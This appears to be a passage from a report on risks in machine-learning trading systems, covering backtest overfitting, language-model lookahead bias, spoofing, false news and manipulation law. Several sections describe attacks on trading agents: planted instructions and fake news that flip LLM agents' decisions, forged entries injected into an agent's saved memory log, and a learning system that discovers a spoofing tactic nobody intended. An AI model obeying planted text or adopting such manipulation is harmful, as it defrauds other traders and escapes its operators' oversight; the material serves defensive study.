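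Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years and normally distributed returns. The formula gives more than 99.9% if it was the only strategy the researcher tried, 96% if it was the best of 10, 79% if it was the best of 100, and 54% if it was the best of 1,000. These percentages measure how surprising the result would be if every strategy tried was worthless and this one was just the luckiest. They are not the probability that the strategy works, which would also depend on how many good strategies there were to find.

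*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* applied this to its own strategies after 545 trials, with only 139 days of test data. To pass, a strategy needed a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 a year, and none came close.

The formula needs an accurate count of trials, and people forget their failures. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), which studies language models that invent trading strategies, uses a ledger that automatically records every strategy the search evaluates, including each refinement of an earlier one. Automatic recording matters more now that a program can try thousands of variants overnight. But no ledger includes the trials behind a published idea that a researcher borrowed.

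Most trials also resemble each other, so a thousand versions of one strategy with slightly different settings amount to far fewer than a thousand independent attempts. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) grouped 2,304 trials into nine clusters and counted them as nine independent trials. Even with that lower count, its strategy failed, with a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.09 against a threshold of 0.11. Clustering is reasonable, but a hopeful researcher could adjust the number of clusters until a strategy passes, so a firm should probably choose the method in advance.

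The simplest safeguard is a final test period that nobody looks at until the strategy is finished. It works only once, because if the strategy fails and the researcher changes it and tests again on the same period, the final test becomes another trial. Enforcing this limit presumably requires someone other than the researcher to hold the data.

A final test also can't confirm that a modestly profitable strategy works. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) calculates that a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 43 years of data before one can be 99.9% confident that it isn't noise. One year of unseen data can expose a strategy whose excellent backtest was an illusion, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a slightly profitable strategy is real.

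### Language models that have read about the test period

A model trained on data from after the test period can bring later information into a backtest, even if every input is correctly dated. In July 2020 Kodak announced a $765 million government loan, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker and the date of the rise, and asked whether the price went up or down. The model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. If a backtest includes the loan announcement in this model's prompt, a correct forecast may reflect recall of the price rise rather than forecasting ability.

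The researchers asked the model similar questions about many companies and dates, and measured how confident its answers were. Its forecasts from news headlines worked better where its confidence was higher. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence raised the effect of a forecast by about 32%. The pattern disappeared in 2024, after the model's training data ended.

Other models have memorized a great deal too. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the S&P 500's closing level on thousands of dates. Its average error was 0.61% for dates before its training cutoff and 16.87% for dates after. Wang asked the newer GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares moved over 20-day periods in 2022, and it got the direction right 75% of the time.

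Telling a language model to ignore what it learned after a given date doesn't work. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and forecast whether quarterly economic growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of those after. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5 to answer as of a past date. The share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed. A firm also can't rely on asking the model what it knows, because GPT-5 correctly answered 61% of questions about facts it said it did not know.

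Hiding names and dates is more promising but still unreliable. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the names, numbers, places and dates from a talk to investors by the furniture company Ethan Allen, and GPT-4o still identified the company, quarter and year. But *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 produced better returns from headlines without company names, even for dates in its training period. The model's information about the companies apparently interfered with its analysis more than hindsight helped.

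A date alone can be enough to make a model forecast with hindsight. Jia gave models real economic data labeled with a date that was wrong by five and a half years. In all six models from 2026, forecasts shifted with the false date and were more pessimistic when that date fell in a crisis.

The safest test uses only events after the model's training data end. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared five trading agents built on GPT-4o in two half-years, one before the cutoff and one after, in which the market rose by almost the same amount. The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower after the cutoff. The exact size of the drop means little, because half a year is a very short time for measuring a Sharpe ratio and the five agents share one model, so their results are not independent. But *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) found something similar for inflation,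 where ChatGPT's forecasts matched standard methods in simulated past tests but were largely inaccurate in real time.

Testing after the cutoff leaves little data, and every new model shortens the test period. The cutoff is also uncertain. Jia found that models' knowledge stopped as much as eight months before the date their makers gave. That error is harmless here because it only makes the test period shorter than it could be. A vendor updating a model it hosts is a bigger danger, so the firm should record which version it used.

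The cleanest remedy is to train a separate model for each year, using only text that existed by then. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, built twelve, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each classified the following year's headlines as good, bad or neutral for a share, and the researchers formed a portfolio from the answers. They then let the 2024 model classify all the years, and repeated the comparison with other researchers' dated models. The last row comes from a different experiment, which Ren and colleagues summarise:

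| Model | Sharpe ratio without look-ahead | Sharpe ratio with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT-instruct | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| PIT-4B | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| PIT-4B, fine-tuned | 0.86 | 1.46 |
| ChronoGPT-Instruct | 0.95 | 1.53 and 1.76, from two ordinary models |

Hindsight improved the results in every row, but much of the apparent skill remained without it. In the last row, the ordinary models were also larger or had more training data, which could explain part of the gap. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) therefore concludes that *at least* 54% of the predictability is genuine.

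Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), who built the language model PIT-4B, found in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* that hindsight gave no benefit in portfolios they adjusted monthly. One version did better without it. Perhaps a model is more likely to memorize a share's jump the day after a headline than to extract anything useful from a month of mixed news. The bias evidently depends on the task, so a firm has to measure it on its own tasks.

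These dated models are small. DatedGPT has 1.3 billion parameters and PIT-4B has 4 billion. Qian and colleagues found that the small dated models they tested scored near chance on factual questions, even for years before their cutoffs. A trading firm may be unwilling to accept such a weak model just to get a clean backtest.

A firm that already uses a language model to score news, as in FMSB's example of a currency dealer, can also save each live score with its time and the model's version, and train later models on those saved scores. If the firm upgrades the language model and rescores ten years of old news with the new version, the resulting history will be consistent but full of hindsight.

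### Prices the firm moved itself

A firm's own trading also affects the prices in its training data. Suppose a model forecasts a rise, the firm buys 10,000 shares, and the price goes from $10.00 to $10.05. Without the order, the price would have gone to $10.02. The 3-cent difference is the firm's market impact, which *Diffusive Market Impact* (2026) defines as the gap between the actual price and what the price would have been if the trader had not traded.

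If the price rises 5 cents after the model forecasts a rise, and the firm's own buying caused 3 of them, the training set still records a 5-cent rise. At the next retraining the model becomes more confident, so the firm buys more, pushes the price further and collects even better-looking records. The firm can't keep most of the extra 3 cents as profit, because selling the shares pushes the price back down. An ordinary backtest wrongly assumes that recorded prices would have been the same whatever the system did, so it can't reveal manipulation.

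A firm knows which orders it sent, so it can tag its own orders and trades in the stored data to ensure they are not counted as other people's interest. If buyers are bidding for 1,000 shares and the firm's own bids account for 400, the model's input should show demand for 600.

It does not reveal the $10.02, which never appeared in any market. It also misses the orders of other traders who reacted to the firm's buying. Deleting every period in which the firm traded would introduce selection bias. The firm trades when its model predicts a price move, so the remaining data would mostly come from times when the model predicted none.

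The firm also cannot measure its market impact just by comparing its order sizes with the price moves that followed. *Market Impact Estimation via Causal Foundation Models* (2026) explains that informed traders buy because they expect a rise, so their orders predict moves they did not cause. The better the firm's forecasts, the more this method overstates its impact.

The firm could get a cleaner answer from an experiment in which it skips one trade in twenty at random and compares what happens to the price. If the price rises by 5 cents on average after the trades and 2 cents after the skipped ones, the impact is about 3 cents. Because prices are noisy, the firm needs a large sample. If prices typically vary by 10 cents over the period, it needs about 100 skipped trades, and so 2,000 signals, to measure the impact to within a cent or so. The firm gives up the profit on the skipped trades,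 and the estimate may become outdated. *Diffusive Market Impact* warns that the market can adapt to a lasting change in how a firm trades, so a firm that doubles its order size should run the experiment again.

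## Protecting the model from data planted by others

A firm can tag its own orders, but it can't tell which of other traders' orders are false. False orders can mislead a live model or one later trained on the records. False news can also mislead a trading program, even when no one places a false order.

### False orders and live forecasts

In 2020 Goldblum and colleagues showed how few orders it might take to mislead a price-forecasting model. They trained their models on Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from autumn 2019, then searched for extra orders that would make a forecast wrong. These orders cut the accuracy of one neural network for Ford from 37% to 7%. They made up about 0.4% of the shares in the book and would have cost some $24,000 if they had all traded. Few did, so the average cost was under a dollar before fees. Random orders worth over $2 million lowered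 accuracy only to 33%.

No real attacker could have done this, because the search used the model's internal settings, the correct answer and the whole minute of data, including the end. The researchers therefore also tried a fixed pattern of orders, worked out in advance on one model and used against another. The best pattern added 0.8% to the book and changed 40% of the second model's correct forecasts to the answer the attacker wanted. But this test still used recorded prices, so no other trader reacted to the false orders, and nobody tried to profit from the wrong forecasts.

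The second model had seemed fairly resistant to the direct attack. That attack follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input does the most damage, and this model's gradient was apparently a poor guide to effective attacks. A firm that tests its models only with direct attacks could wrongly conclude that a model like this is safe.

The size-weighted average price, the models' only input, was also easy to distort. In the small order book from the first section, 100 extra shares bid at $9.98 move the average almost twice as far as 100 extra shares bid at $9.99. The orders least likely to trade, which are the cheapest to fake, therefore move the average the most.

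### What spoofing costs traders who read the book

*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) describes an artificial market in which some traders react to the order book, using recent orders and trades to estimate which prices will be accepted. Others ignore it and rely on their own estimates of what the security is worth. A spoofer keeps a large buy order one price step behind the best bid.

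With one spoofer in the market, prices rose in every setting where some traders used the order book. With 28 traders, those who used the book lost a combined 184 points of trading gains, roughly 1% of the market's total, while those who ignored it gained 19. When the researchers let traders change strategy, fewer used the book, but in most settings some still did because it remained useful despite the spoofing.

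Ignoring part of the book worked better. Without spoofing, traders who ignored orders at the best prices earned 8 to 10 points less out of about 650, while those who ignored only the second-best prices lost nothing measurable. The second-best price was also where the spoofer's order did most harm, and ignoring it removed nearly all of the price distortion. A spoofer can move further back, but in one typical setting that cut the extra profit from spoofing from 61 points to 17, and then to 4. (The researchers also tested an exchange that hides the best few prices from everyone. This helped in calm markets and backfired when the security's value changed sharply, but a firm can't impose it anyway.)

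A real spoofer has more choices than the simulated one, especially where the minimum price step is tiny, as it is for Bitcoin. In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) studied 88 million orders on the Coinbase exchange from four days in December 2024. Their model forecasts how each new order will change the price over the next second. They used it to calculate whether the order would help someone trying to sell $100 of Bitcoin, allowing for the risk that the order itself is filled.

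Of the 8.6 million orders worth at least $4,500, 31% would have helped a spoofer. The data don't identify traders, and a genuine order of the same size at the same price would get the same result, so this figure doesn't estimate how much spoofing took place. The effects were small. The price moved an average of 0.15 basis points in a spoofer's favour after these orders, compared with 0.05 after other large orders.

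The results on orders' distance from the best price are more useful for defence. Orders affected forecasts more when they were closer to the best price, but none of the large suspicious orders were at that price, where they would be likely to trade. They were on average 7.5 basis points away, compared with 4.1 for other large orders. Bitcoin orders also affected forecasts for Ether, another cryptocurrency, more clearly than Ether orders affected forecasts for Bitcoin, so a firm that trades Ether and filters only the Ether order book may miss false Bitcoin orders that affect its forecasts.

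### Features that are harder to fake

Take the first section's false order to buy 2,400 shares just below the best bid. Here is how it changes the percentage of waiting shares that are buy orders, depending on how the feature counts them:

| How the feature counts shares | Before | After | What the spoofer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 50% | 83% | Nothing more needed |
| A quarter weight behind the best price | 56% | 76% | Place a bigger order |
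| At most 400 shares at each price | 50% | 54% | Spread the order over many prices |
| Best prices only | 60% | 60% | Bid at the best price and risk a trade |
| Only orders at least a second old | 50% | 50% | Leave the order in the book for longer |

Every countermove requires the spoofer to put more money on display or accept a greater risk of an unwanted trade. Wang (2023), in *Combining Agent-Based Simulation and Adversarial Learning to Detect Market Manipulation*, found a similar tradeoff in a simulation where a spoofer learned to look like a market maker, a trader who offers to buy and sell at the same time. The disguised orders moved prices less and were filled more often.

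The cap on shares at each price is probably a better place to start than the age rule. It keeps some information from every price and needs no record of individual orders. The age rule is attractive because spoof orders often disappear quickly. A British enforcement case that Wang and colleagues use as an illustration took 0.6 seconds from start to finish. But the rule would also throw away much of the honest information. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which traders cancelled 95% of Nasdaq limit orders, and the median order lasted less than a second. A fast trading firm could hardly wait a second for the information that remained.

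A firm can also keep the features unchanged and use adversarial training, which adds false orders to the training examples so that the model learns to forecast correctly despite them. Goldblum and colleagues did not test this. Adversarial training usually keeps the original answer for each altered example. That makes sense for photographs, because changing a few pixels doesn't turn a cat into a dog, but a false order can change the right answer because other traders respond to it. If a false order to buy 2,400 shares appears, the price may rise for a few seconds, and a model trained to ignore the order would miss the rise. The firm would need a market simulator to work out the new answer, and the model would then depend on how realistically the simulated traders behave. The model would also learn to resist only the attacks included in its training.

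### False orders in later training data

Spoofing can distort a model trained later on the same market data, even if the model trading at the time ignored it. Suppose a training set has a million rows, and in 50 of them more than 80% of waiting shares are buy orders. The price rises by an average of two cents in the minute after these readings. A spoofer then creates 50 more such readings, each followed by a one-cent rise that disappears within the minute. A model trained to forecast a minute ahead will now predict a rise of one cent instead of two, although the spoofer added only one row for every 20,000. A model that forecasts ten seconds ahead may learn to treat the false orders as a signal to buy, which helps the spoofer next time.

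Wang mentions this kind of poisoning in a 2023 talk but gives no results on it. There seems to be little direct evidence on how much spoofing has damaged real trading models through their training data, so the case for the following defences rests mainly on reasoning.

One defence is to limit how much any single day can influence the model. If the 50 false readings all came on two afternoons and the genuine ones were spread over a month, the firm could calculate the average price move for each day and take the median of those averages. The two afternoons would then have little effect on the result. The disadvantage is that this also reduces the effect of the most informative days, such as the day of a crash.

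Another is to exclude periods when the firm suspects manipulation. Enforcement orders identify some of these periods, but typically years too late, and statistical methods flag too much data. Dropping every large order that Fabre and Challet's method marks as suspicious would remove nearly a third of large orders. Exclusion can also backfire, because a model trained without examples of a large order vanishing and the price falling back will treat the next false order as genuine demand. As with doubtful prices, it seems better to flag suspect periods than to delete them, and to compare models trained with and without them.

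Firms also need to protect the notes that many language-model agents save on past decisions and read before making the next one. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, examined the public code of seven academic trading agents and found four that reuse saved material without checking it. In one of the four, TradingAgents, an attacker can plant text that imitates the marker between log entries, creating a fake entry with a decision the agent never made and a false lesson from it. A firm can avoid this by having ordinary code write the log from the broker's records. It should also store the source of every note so that it can delete notes based on stories that turn out to be false.

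### False news

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. A rule to ignore obscure accounts would have rejected the false post about a tariff pause in April 2025, but it would have accepted the AP post.

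*Fake News, Real Crashes* tests how planted text affects a trading agent built on a language model. The main agent used GPT-4o mini, a cheap model from 2024, and made about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. Planted instructions, such as to ignore its rules, changed the agent's decision 14% of the time. False information about a company or its shares did so 62% of the time, and two 30-word reports, one of a chief executive's arrest and one of a finance chief's resignation, changed the decision every time on every stock. The agent could act on these reports without breaking any rules, because its job was to trade on news.

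In a small test, removing the named source or the urgent tone from the arrest story cut its success rate from 100% to zero, even though the claim stayed the same. But a filter that rejects urgent stories with named sources would also reject most real breaking news. Mixing the story in with 240 other headlines did not stop it from working.

Newer models were not reliably better at resisting false stories. GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of cases on a selection of the strongest attacks, about the same as the older GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the researchers marked the false story as adversarial, but it did so 46% of the time when the story appeared as an ordinary headline at the top of the feed. Real attackers don't mark their stories as false, so a firm should test with unmarked ones.

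A firm should also invent new hoaxes for its tests, because a model may recognize old ones. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, the same two researchers showed old hoaxes to three more recent models. Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in 28% of cases after reading the 2013 post, and most of its other answers mentioned the hack or called the post a hoax. When the researchers replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", it sold in 96% of cases. It had evidently memorized the event, much as other models have memorized past share prices. GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always held its shares and asked for confirmation. But all three models sold everything after reading a fake press release about the technology company Emulex. In 2000, that release had wiped $2.2 billion off the company's market value in 16 minutes.

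False news can change a trading agent's decisions without causing a loss, so a firm should measure both decisions and returns. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, a single false story had little effect on the agent's final balance, and a long campaign of false good news raised it on average because the market happened to rise. *TradeTrap* (2025) fed false news to two kinds of agent. One kind still followed the false stories in its decisions, and its returns stayed fairly stable only because its fixed procedure limited what it could do.

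### Checking a story before trading on it

A provenance check shows where a story came from, but not whether it is true. The strictest version accepts only official company filings, which are hard to fake, but this excludes most scoops. A looser version accepts stories from a list of trusted outlets. The four hoaxes in the Wang and Saxena experiment came from a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service, so the looser version would probably have let them all through.

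Requiring a second source gives more protection if the sources are independent. An attacker can post the same claim from five accounts, and an outlet may repeat another's report. The program therefore has to group stories that make the same claim and trace each one back to its origin, which is difficult in seconds. In the researchers' simulated market, the fake headline had no second source, so a rule requiring one necessarily removed its effect completely. When they let the check fail for half of the 400 agents, the price still fell by at least 5% in 88% of runs.

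Dividing the work between several copies of a model is a cheaper substitute. When three analysts reported to a fourth program that summarised their views for the trader, false stories changed 9% of decisions instead of 75%. When the analysts debated instead, the figure was 74%, because the debate led them to agree. The 9% is encouraging, but all the analysts read the same feed. The researchers also didn't test true stories of the same kind, so the arrangement may just make the trader less likely to act on any dramatic headline.

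All of these checks take time, and whether the delay is worth it depends on how fast the firm is. Suppose a firm holds a $10 share when a story breaks that the chief executive has been arrested. If the firm sells at once, it gets $9.80. If it waits for a second source and the story is true, it gets $9.50. If the story is false, the price returns to $10. Selling at once gains 30 cents if the story is true and loses 20 if it is false, so it pays on average if the probability of truth is above

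$$\frac{20}{20+30}=40\%$$

A slower firm might get only $9.60 by selling without confirmation. It could then gain 10 cents or lose 40 cents, so it should wait unless it is at least 80% sure.

Agents built on language models are often in the slower group. Wang and Saxena measured about four minutes for a decision by TradingAgents, longer than the whole fall in April 2013. Such an agent loses little by waiting a bit longer for a second source. Selling quickly can lose money even when the news is true, if all the agents act alike. When the value of the simulated share really fell by 8%, 400 agents without safeguards pushed the price well below its new value, and their owners ended up 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had held on. But a very long wait can erase the whole advantage of trading on news, as with the evening headlines in the previous section, which were worthless by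 the next morning's open.

A firm can compromise by limiting how much it trades on an unconfirmed story. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, one false story typically led the agent to commit about $16,000 of the $20,000 it could spend. A 10% cap would have reduced that to $2,000. The researchers proposed such a cap but did not test it. The cap should apply to each claim, not each source, or an attacker could get around it by using more accounts. It would also reduce the firm's profit on true stories until they are confirmed.

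A market maker can also cancel its waiting orders and stop trading until it knows more. This protects the firm at little cost, but if many firms do it at once, the order book empties, as it did for Berkshire Hathaway shares in June 2024.

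## Turning the law on manipulation into rules for a system

A market maker can legally cancel its orders to protect itself when a rumour breaks, but spoofers also cancel orders. A firm that wants to stop its own system from spoofing has to turn the difference into something a computer can check. US law makes this difficult because the difference depends on what somebody intended.

### What US and EU law forbid

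The US Commodity Exchange Act, which covers futures and some other derivatives, defines spoofing as entering a buy or sell order "with the intent to cancel" it before it trades. (Separate securities laws cover shares.) The CFTC, which regulates those markets, explains how it interprets the ban in *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013). Careless or even reckless trading is not spoofing, and a trader may cancel an order as part of a good-faith attempt to trade. But a single order can break the law, and a partly filled order can still be spoofing if the trader meant from the start to cancel all of it. Some firms and industry groups wanted the CFTC to require proof that the trader meant to mislead others, but it refused because the statute contains no such requirement.

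The standard is lower near the close, where the same part of the Act forbids intentional *or reckless* disregard for orderly trading during the period that determines the settlement price, the official price for valuing positions. The CFTC takes "reckless" to mean so careless that it is very hard to believe the trader didn't know what they were doing. The rule covers completed trades as well as cancelled orders, but a large effect on the settlement price is not enough by itself to break it.

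Article 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), usually called the Market Abuse Regulation, instead treats an order or trade as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or if it is likely to secure an artificial price. Traders have a defence if they show both that they had legitimate reasons and that they followed an officially accepted market practice. This part of the article does not mention intent. The omission looks deliberate, because the parts on spreading false information and submitting false benchmark data apply only to people who knew, or ought to have known, that it was false.

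Traders have names for several patterns that these laws cover:

| Pattern | What the trader does | US derivatives law | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layering | Places false orders at several prices to suggest supply or demand | Spoofing: a false appearance of market depth | False signals about supply or demand |
| Quote stuffing | Sends and cancels floods of orders to slow others down | Spoofing: overloading the quotation system | Overloading the order book |
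| Marking the close | Trades near the close to move the closing price | Disregard for orderly trading at the close | Trades at the close that mislead investors |
| Momentum ignition | Starts a price move so that others join in, then profits from it | Spoofing, if the trader means to cancel the orders | Orders that start or worsen a trend |

### Why cancellation alone proves nothing

Suppose a market maker bids for a share at $9.99 and offers it at $10.01. Each time the market moves by a cent, the market maker cancels both orders and enters new ones. After 50 rounds it has placed 100 orders. If two of them traded, it cancelled 98%, although it was willing to trade on any of them when it placed them.

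Michael Coscia, a futures trader convicted of spoofing, argued on appeal that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders and that nothing measurable distinguished his intent from theirs. The court disagreed. Legitimate traders also use orders that cancel automatically, such as a fill-or-kill order, which is canceled unless all of it can trade immediately. But they design those orders to trade if certain conditions are met, while Coscia designed his large orders to avoid trading.

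### What proved intent in the Coscia case

In *United States v. Michael Coscia*, Judge Ripple (2017) describes one round of Coscia's trading in copper futures. It began with an offer to sell five contracts at $3.2755 a pound, slightly above the market. His software then entered large buy orders at $3.2740, $3.2745 and $3.2750. These made demand seem to be rising, and somebody bought the five contracts.

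The software then did the reverse. It bid for five contracts at $3.2750 and entered sell orders for 184 contracts, at $3.2770 and then $3.2765. The price fell, and the software bought the five contracts and cancelled the large orders. All this took about two-thirds of a second. A copper contract covers 25,000 pounds, so the round earned $62.50 before fees. Coscia repeated the process tens of thousands of times over ten weeks in 2011 and made $1.4 million. A jury convicted him in 2015, and he received a three-year prison sentence.

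The most damaging evidence was probably the software's design. Its programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia wanted it to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. The program cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or sooner if one of them began to trade or the small order had traded. It had no such rules for the small orders. When asked why, Coscia replied that this was just how it was programmed.

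Coscia's trading records fitted the design. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of his small orders were filled but only 0.08% of his large ones. On ICE, another exchange, the figures were about 52% and 0.5%. ICE's compliance director testified that traders normally place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at a single rate. Only 0.57% of Coscia's large orders stayed in the order book for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders. His average order was about 16 times as large as his average trade, while for other traders the ratio was between 0.9 and 2.6.

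The court added that no single piece of this evidence necessarily established spoofing. An article in The Hedge Fund Journal concludes that the decision may not support a conviction based on statistics alone. In a case involving a learning system, statistics might be most of the evidence a prosecutor has.

### When nobody wrote the intent into the code

The invented system in the first section learns to enter a buy order for 2,400 shares, sell 200 shares at a better price and then cancel the buy order. Suppose a firm releases a similar system to trade futures without noticing the tactic. The engineers asked only for the highest sale proceeds, which is what every seller wants. They didn't ask for a decoy, and they wrote no line of code that cancels the large order once the sale is complete. The program may not even decide to cancel until after it has placed the order. It may choose again at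 every step whether to keep the order, and always end up cancelling it.

Rules based on intent arguably leave a gap, because the other traders lose as much as they would have lost to Coscia, yet it is hard to name a person who intended to cancel the orders.

One reply is that people at the firm often know more than they do in this story. If tests show the system repeatedly placing large buy orders while it sells, then cancelling them, an engineer who releases it anyway has adopted the tactic, much as Coscia did when he commissioned his program. The firm can also check whether the system regularly cancels orders on one side of the book after a trade on the other, as Coscia's program did. But an engineer who suspects a problem and avoids checking is probably only reckless, and the law on spoofing requires more than recklessness.

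The firm's position gets much worse after a warning. Once an exchange has asked about the orders, or the firm's own surveillance has flagged them, the people who keep the system running know what it does. Knowing that a program will cancel is not quite the same as intending it to, and the Coscia case does not settle the point because he ordered the design himself. Still, a jury could easily infer intent from a decision to ignore the alert. (A firm's lawyers may worry that written rules and alerts will become evidence against it. They will, if nobody acts on them.)

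Other rules don't depend on an intent to cancel. A separate CFTC rule against manipulative devices covers reckless as well as intentional deception. In the EU, the 2,400-share order could count as a false signal even if nobody planned to send one. Someone still has to decide what makes a signal false, since an order of the same size that the firm wants filled may move the price just as much. But they can decide by measuring how the system treats its orders, without having to establish the program's intent. Article 12 can also apply to individuals who take part in the decision to trade, as far as national law allows. It is less clear whether that includes an engineer who chose the system's reward months earlier.

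The CFTC also requires the firms it registers to supervise their trading diligently, and the EU regulation requires trading firms to have systems that detect and report suspicious orders. A regulator can punish a failure of supervision without proving that anyone intended to spoof. This gives firms a reason to look for spoofing, though the duty does less to address spoofing that reasonable checks miss.

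So the gap seems real but narrow. It mainly concerns a system on a US futures exchange that finds a spoofing tactic nobody foresaw. The gap starts to close at the first warning sign, though a fast system can send a great many orders before then.

### The disputed case against Jane Street

The Indian markets regulator, SEBI, has accused Jane Street of manipulation that did not depend on cancelled orders. In July 2025 SEBI temporarily barred the firm from the Indian market and moved to seize 48.4 billion rupees, then about $570 million, in alleged unlawful gains. Fortune (2025) puts the firm's total trading gains in India at $4.3 billion in just over two years. The accusation is about a trading strategy rather than a learning system, but a program that controlled the same kinds of trades could produce the same pattern.

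SEBI's *Interim Order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street Group* uses 17 January 2024 as a sample day. SEBI alleges that Jane Street first bought bank shares and futures, which supported the Nifty Bank index, while building an options position that would gain if the index fell. SEBI alleges that the firm then sold the shares and futures, which pushed the index down.

This could be profitable because the options position was much larger than the later sales. According to Legal 500, a legal publisher, it grew until it was equivalent to a bet against 394 billion rupees' worth of shares, while the sales came to about 54 billion. A 1% fall in the index would therefore earn roughly 3.9 billion rupees on the options, while selling at 1% lower prices would cost only about half a billion. Legal 500 puts the day's profit at 7.3 billion rupees.

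SEBI also alleges "extended marking the close", meaning heavy trading late in the day to move the index's closing level. According to Informist's *SEBI bars Jane Street entities from securities market on index manipulation*, the firm lost nearly 2 billion rupees over the 15 days of alleged intraday manipulation, and SEBI treated these losses as a cost of the scheme. SEBI also says the firm continued after receiving a cautionary letter, and Moneylife quotes SEBI's order as finding the pattern again in May 2025.

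Jane Street denies any manipulation. In October 2026 its lawyer told the Securities Appellate Tribunal that the bank shares rose and fell irrespective of its trading, and that they rose when it sold, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). This helps the firm but does not clear it, because a large sale can make shares rise less than they otherwise would have, and nobody can observe the price without the sale. The options position is not conclusive either, because honest traders also buy shares and bet against an index at the same time when the two prices are out of line with each other.

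Jane Street told the tribunal that earlier surveillance reports by SEBI and the National Stock Exchange had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). It wants more records of these reviews, along with order logs and details of who was on the other side of its trades. SEBI replied that the firm already had enough material and should explain its trading (Business Standard, 2026, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*).

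On 9 December 2026 the tribunal told SEBI to give Jane Street more documents but set no deadline, according to VCCircle's *SAT asks SEBI to share more documents with Jane Street* (2026). The tribunal has not yet ruled on whether the firm manipulated the market. Jane Street deposited the money, which ended most of the restrictions under the terms in SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025). The firm may trade in India again but has chosen not to until it is cleared.

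### Writing the specification

A useful specification describes each forbidden pattern in plain words, gives a proxy (a measurable sign of the pattern), and names the person responsible for the rule. "Do not manipulate the market" is a poor instruction for an engineer because no program can check it.

A plain rule against false orders could be that the system must not place an order that is worth placing only because other traders will react to it. The 2,400-share buy order breaks this rule because the system is trying to sell, so the order would be pointless if nobody else could see it. The market maker's bid at $9.99 is allowed because the market maker hopes to profit if the bid is filled. This rule is stricter than the US ban on spoofing, since it applies whether or not anyone intended to cancel the order. It suits a firm that cannot measure a program's intent and may also trade in Europe.

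A short specification might look like this:

| The system must not | What the firm measures | Who owns the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Place orders on one side of the book to get a better price on the other | Fill rates on each side; how often a trade on one side comes just before cancellations on the other | Head of trading compliance |
| Flood an exchange with orders | Orders and cancellations per second, and per trade | Head of exchange connections |
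| Trade to move a closing or settlement price | The firm's share of trading near the close, next to every position that gains from the closing price | A risk manager who sees all desks |
| Start a price move in order to trade against those who follow | Price moves during bursts of the firm's own trading, and its trades in the opposite direction soon after | Head of trading compliance, with the model's lead researcher |

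If the firm's proxy compared only large orders with small ones, as the witnesses did in the Coscia case, a system could escape notice by splitting its 2,400 shares into twelve orders of 200, each the same size as its sale. The firm can prevent this by adding up all the orders on each side.

Each owner should be a named person who decides doubtful cases, updates the proxy when the law changes and has the authority to stop the system. It helps if the owner's pay does not depend on the system's profits. The specification should also record which law and market each rule comes from, because conduct that is merely reckless in US futures may be manipulation in European shares.

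A proxy can only point to cases that need a closer look. The European Union treats its own indicators of manipulation the same way. According to an annex to the regulation, they do not necessarily amount to manipulation in themselves. The firm's surveillance team has to decide how strong a signal should trigger an investigation.

The proxy for false orders would miss manipulation that uses only real trades. Suppose a system holds a derivative that pays $5,000 for every cent that a share closes below its current price of $10. Just before the close, the system sells 20,000 shares, which pushes the price down to $9.97. It sells at an average of $9.985, so it loses $300 on the shares but gains $15,000 on the derivative. The proxy for false orders shows nothing unusual because the system cancelled no orders. The proxy for trading near the close would catch the sale, but only if the person responsible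 for that proxy can see the derivative, because the share desk's records alone would show only a slightly clumsy sale.

The false-order proxy can also flag honest traders. On some futures exchanges, orders at the same price share each trade in proportion to their size. A trader who needs 50 contracts and expects only a quarter of any order to be filled might therefore bid for 200, buy 50 and cancel the other 150. If the firm happens to sell a few of the same contracts for another strategy just before the cancellation, the proxy will flag the sequence.

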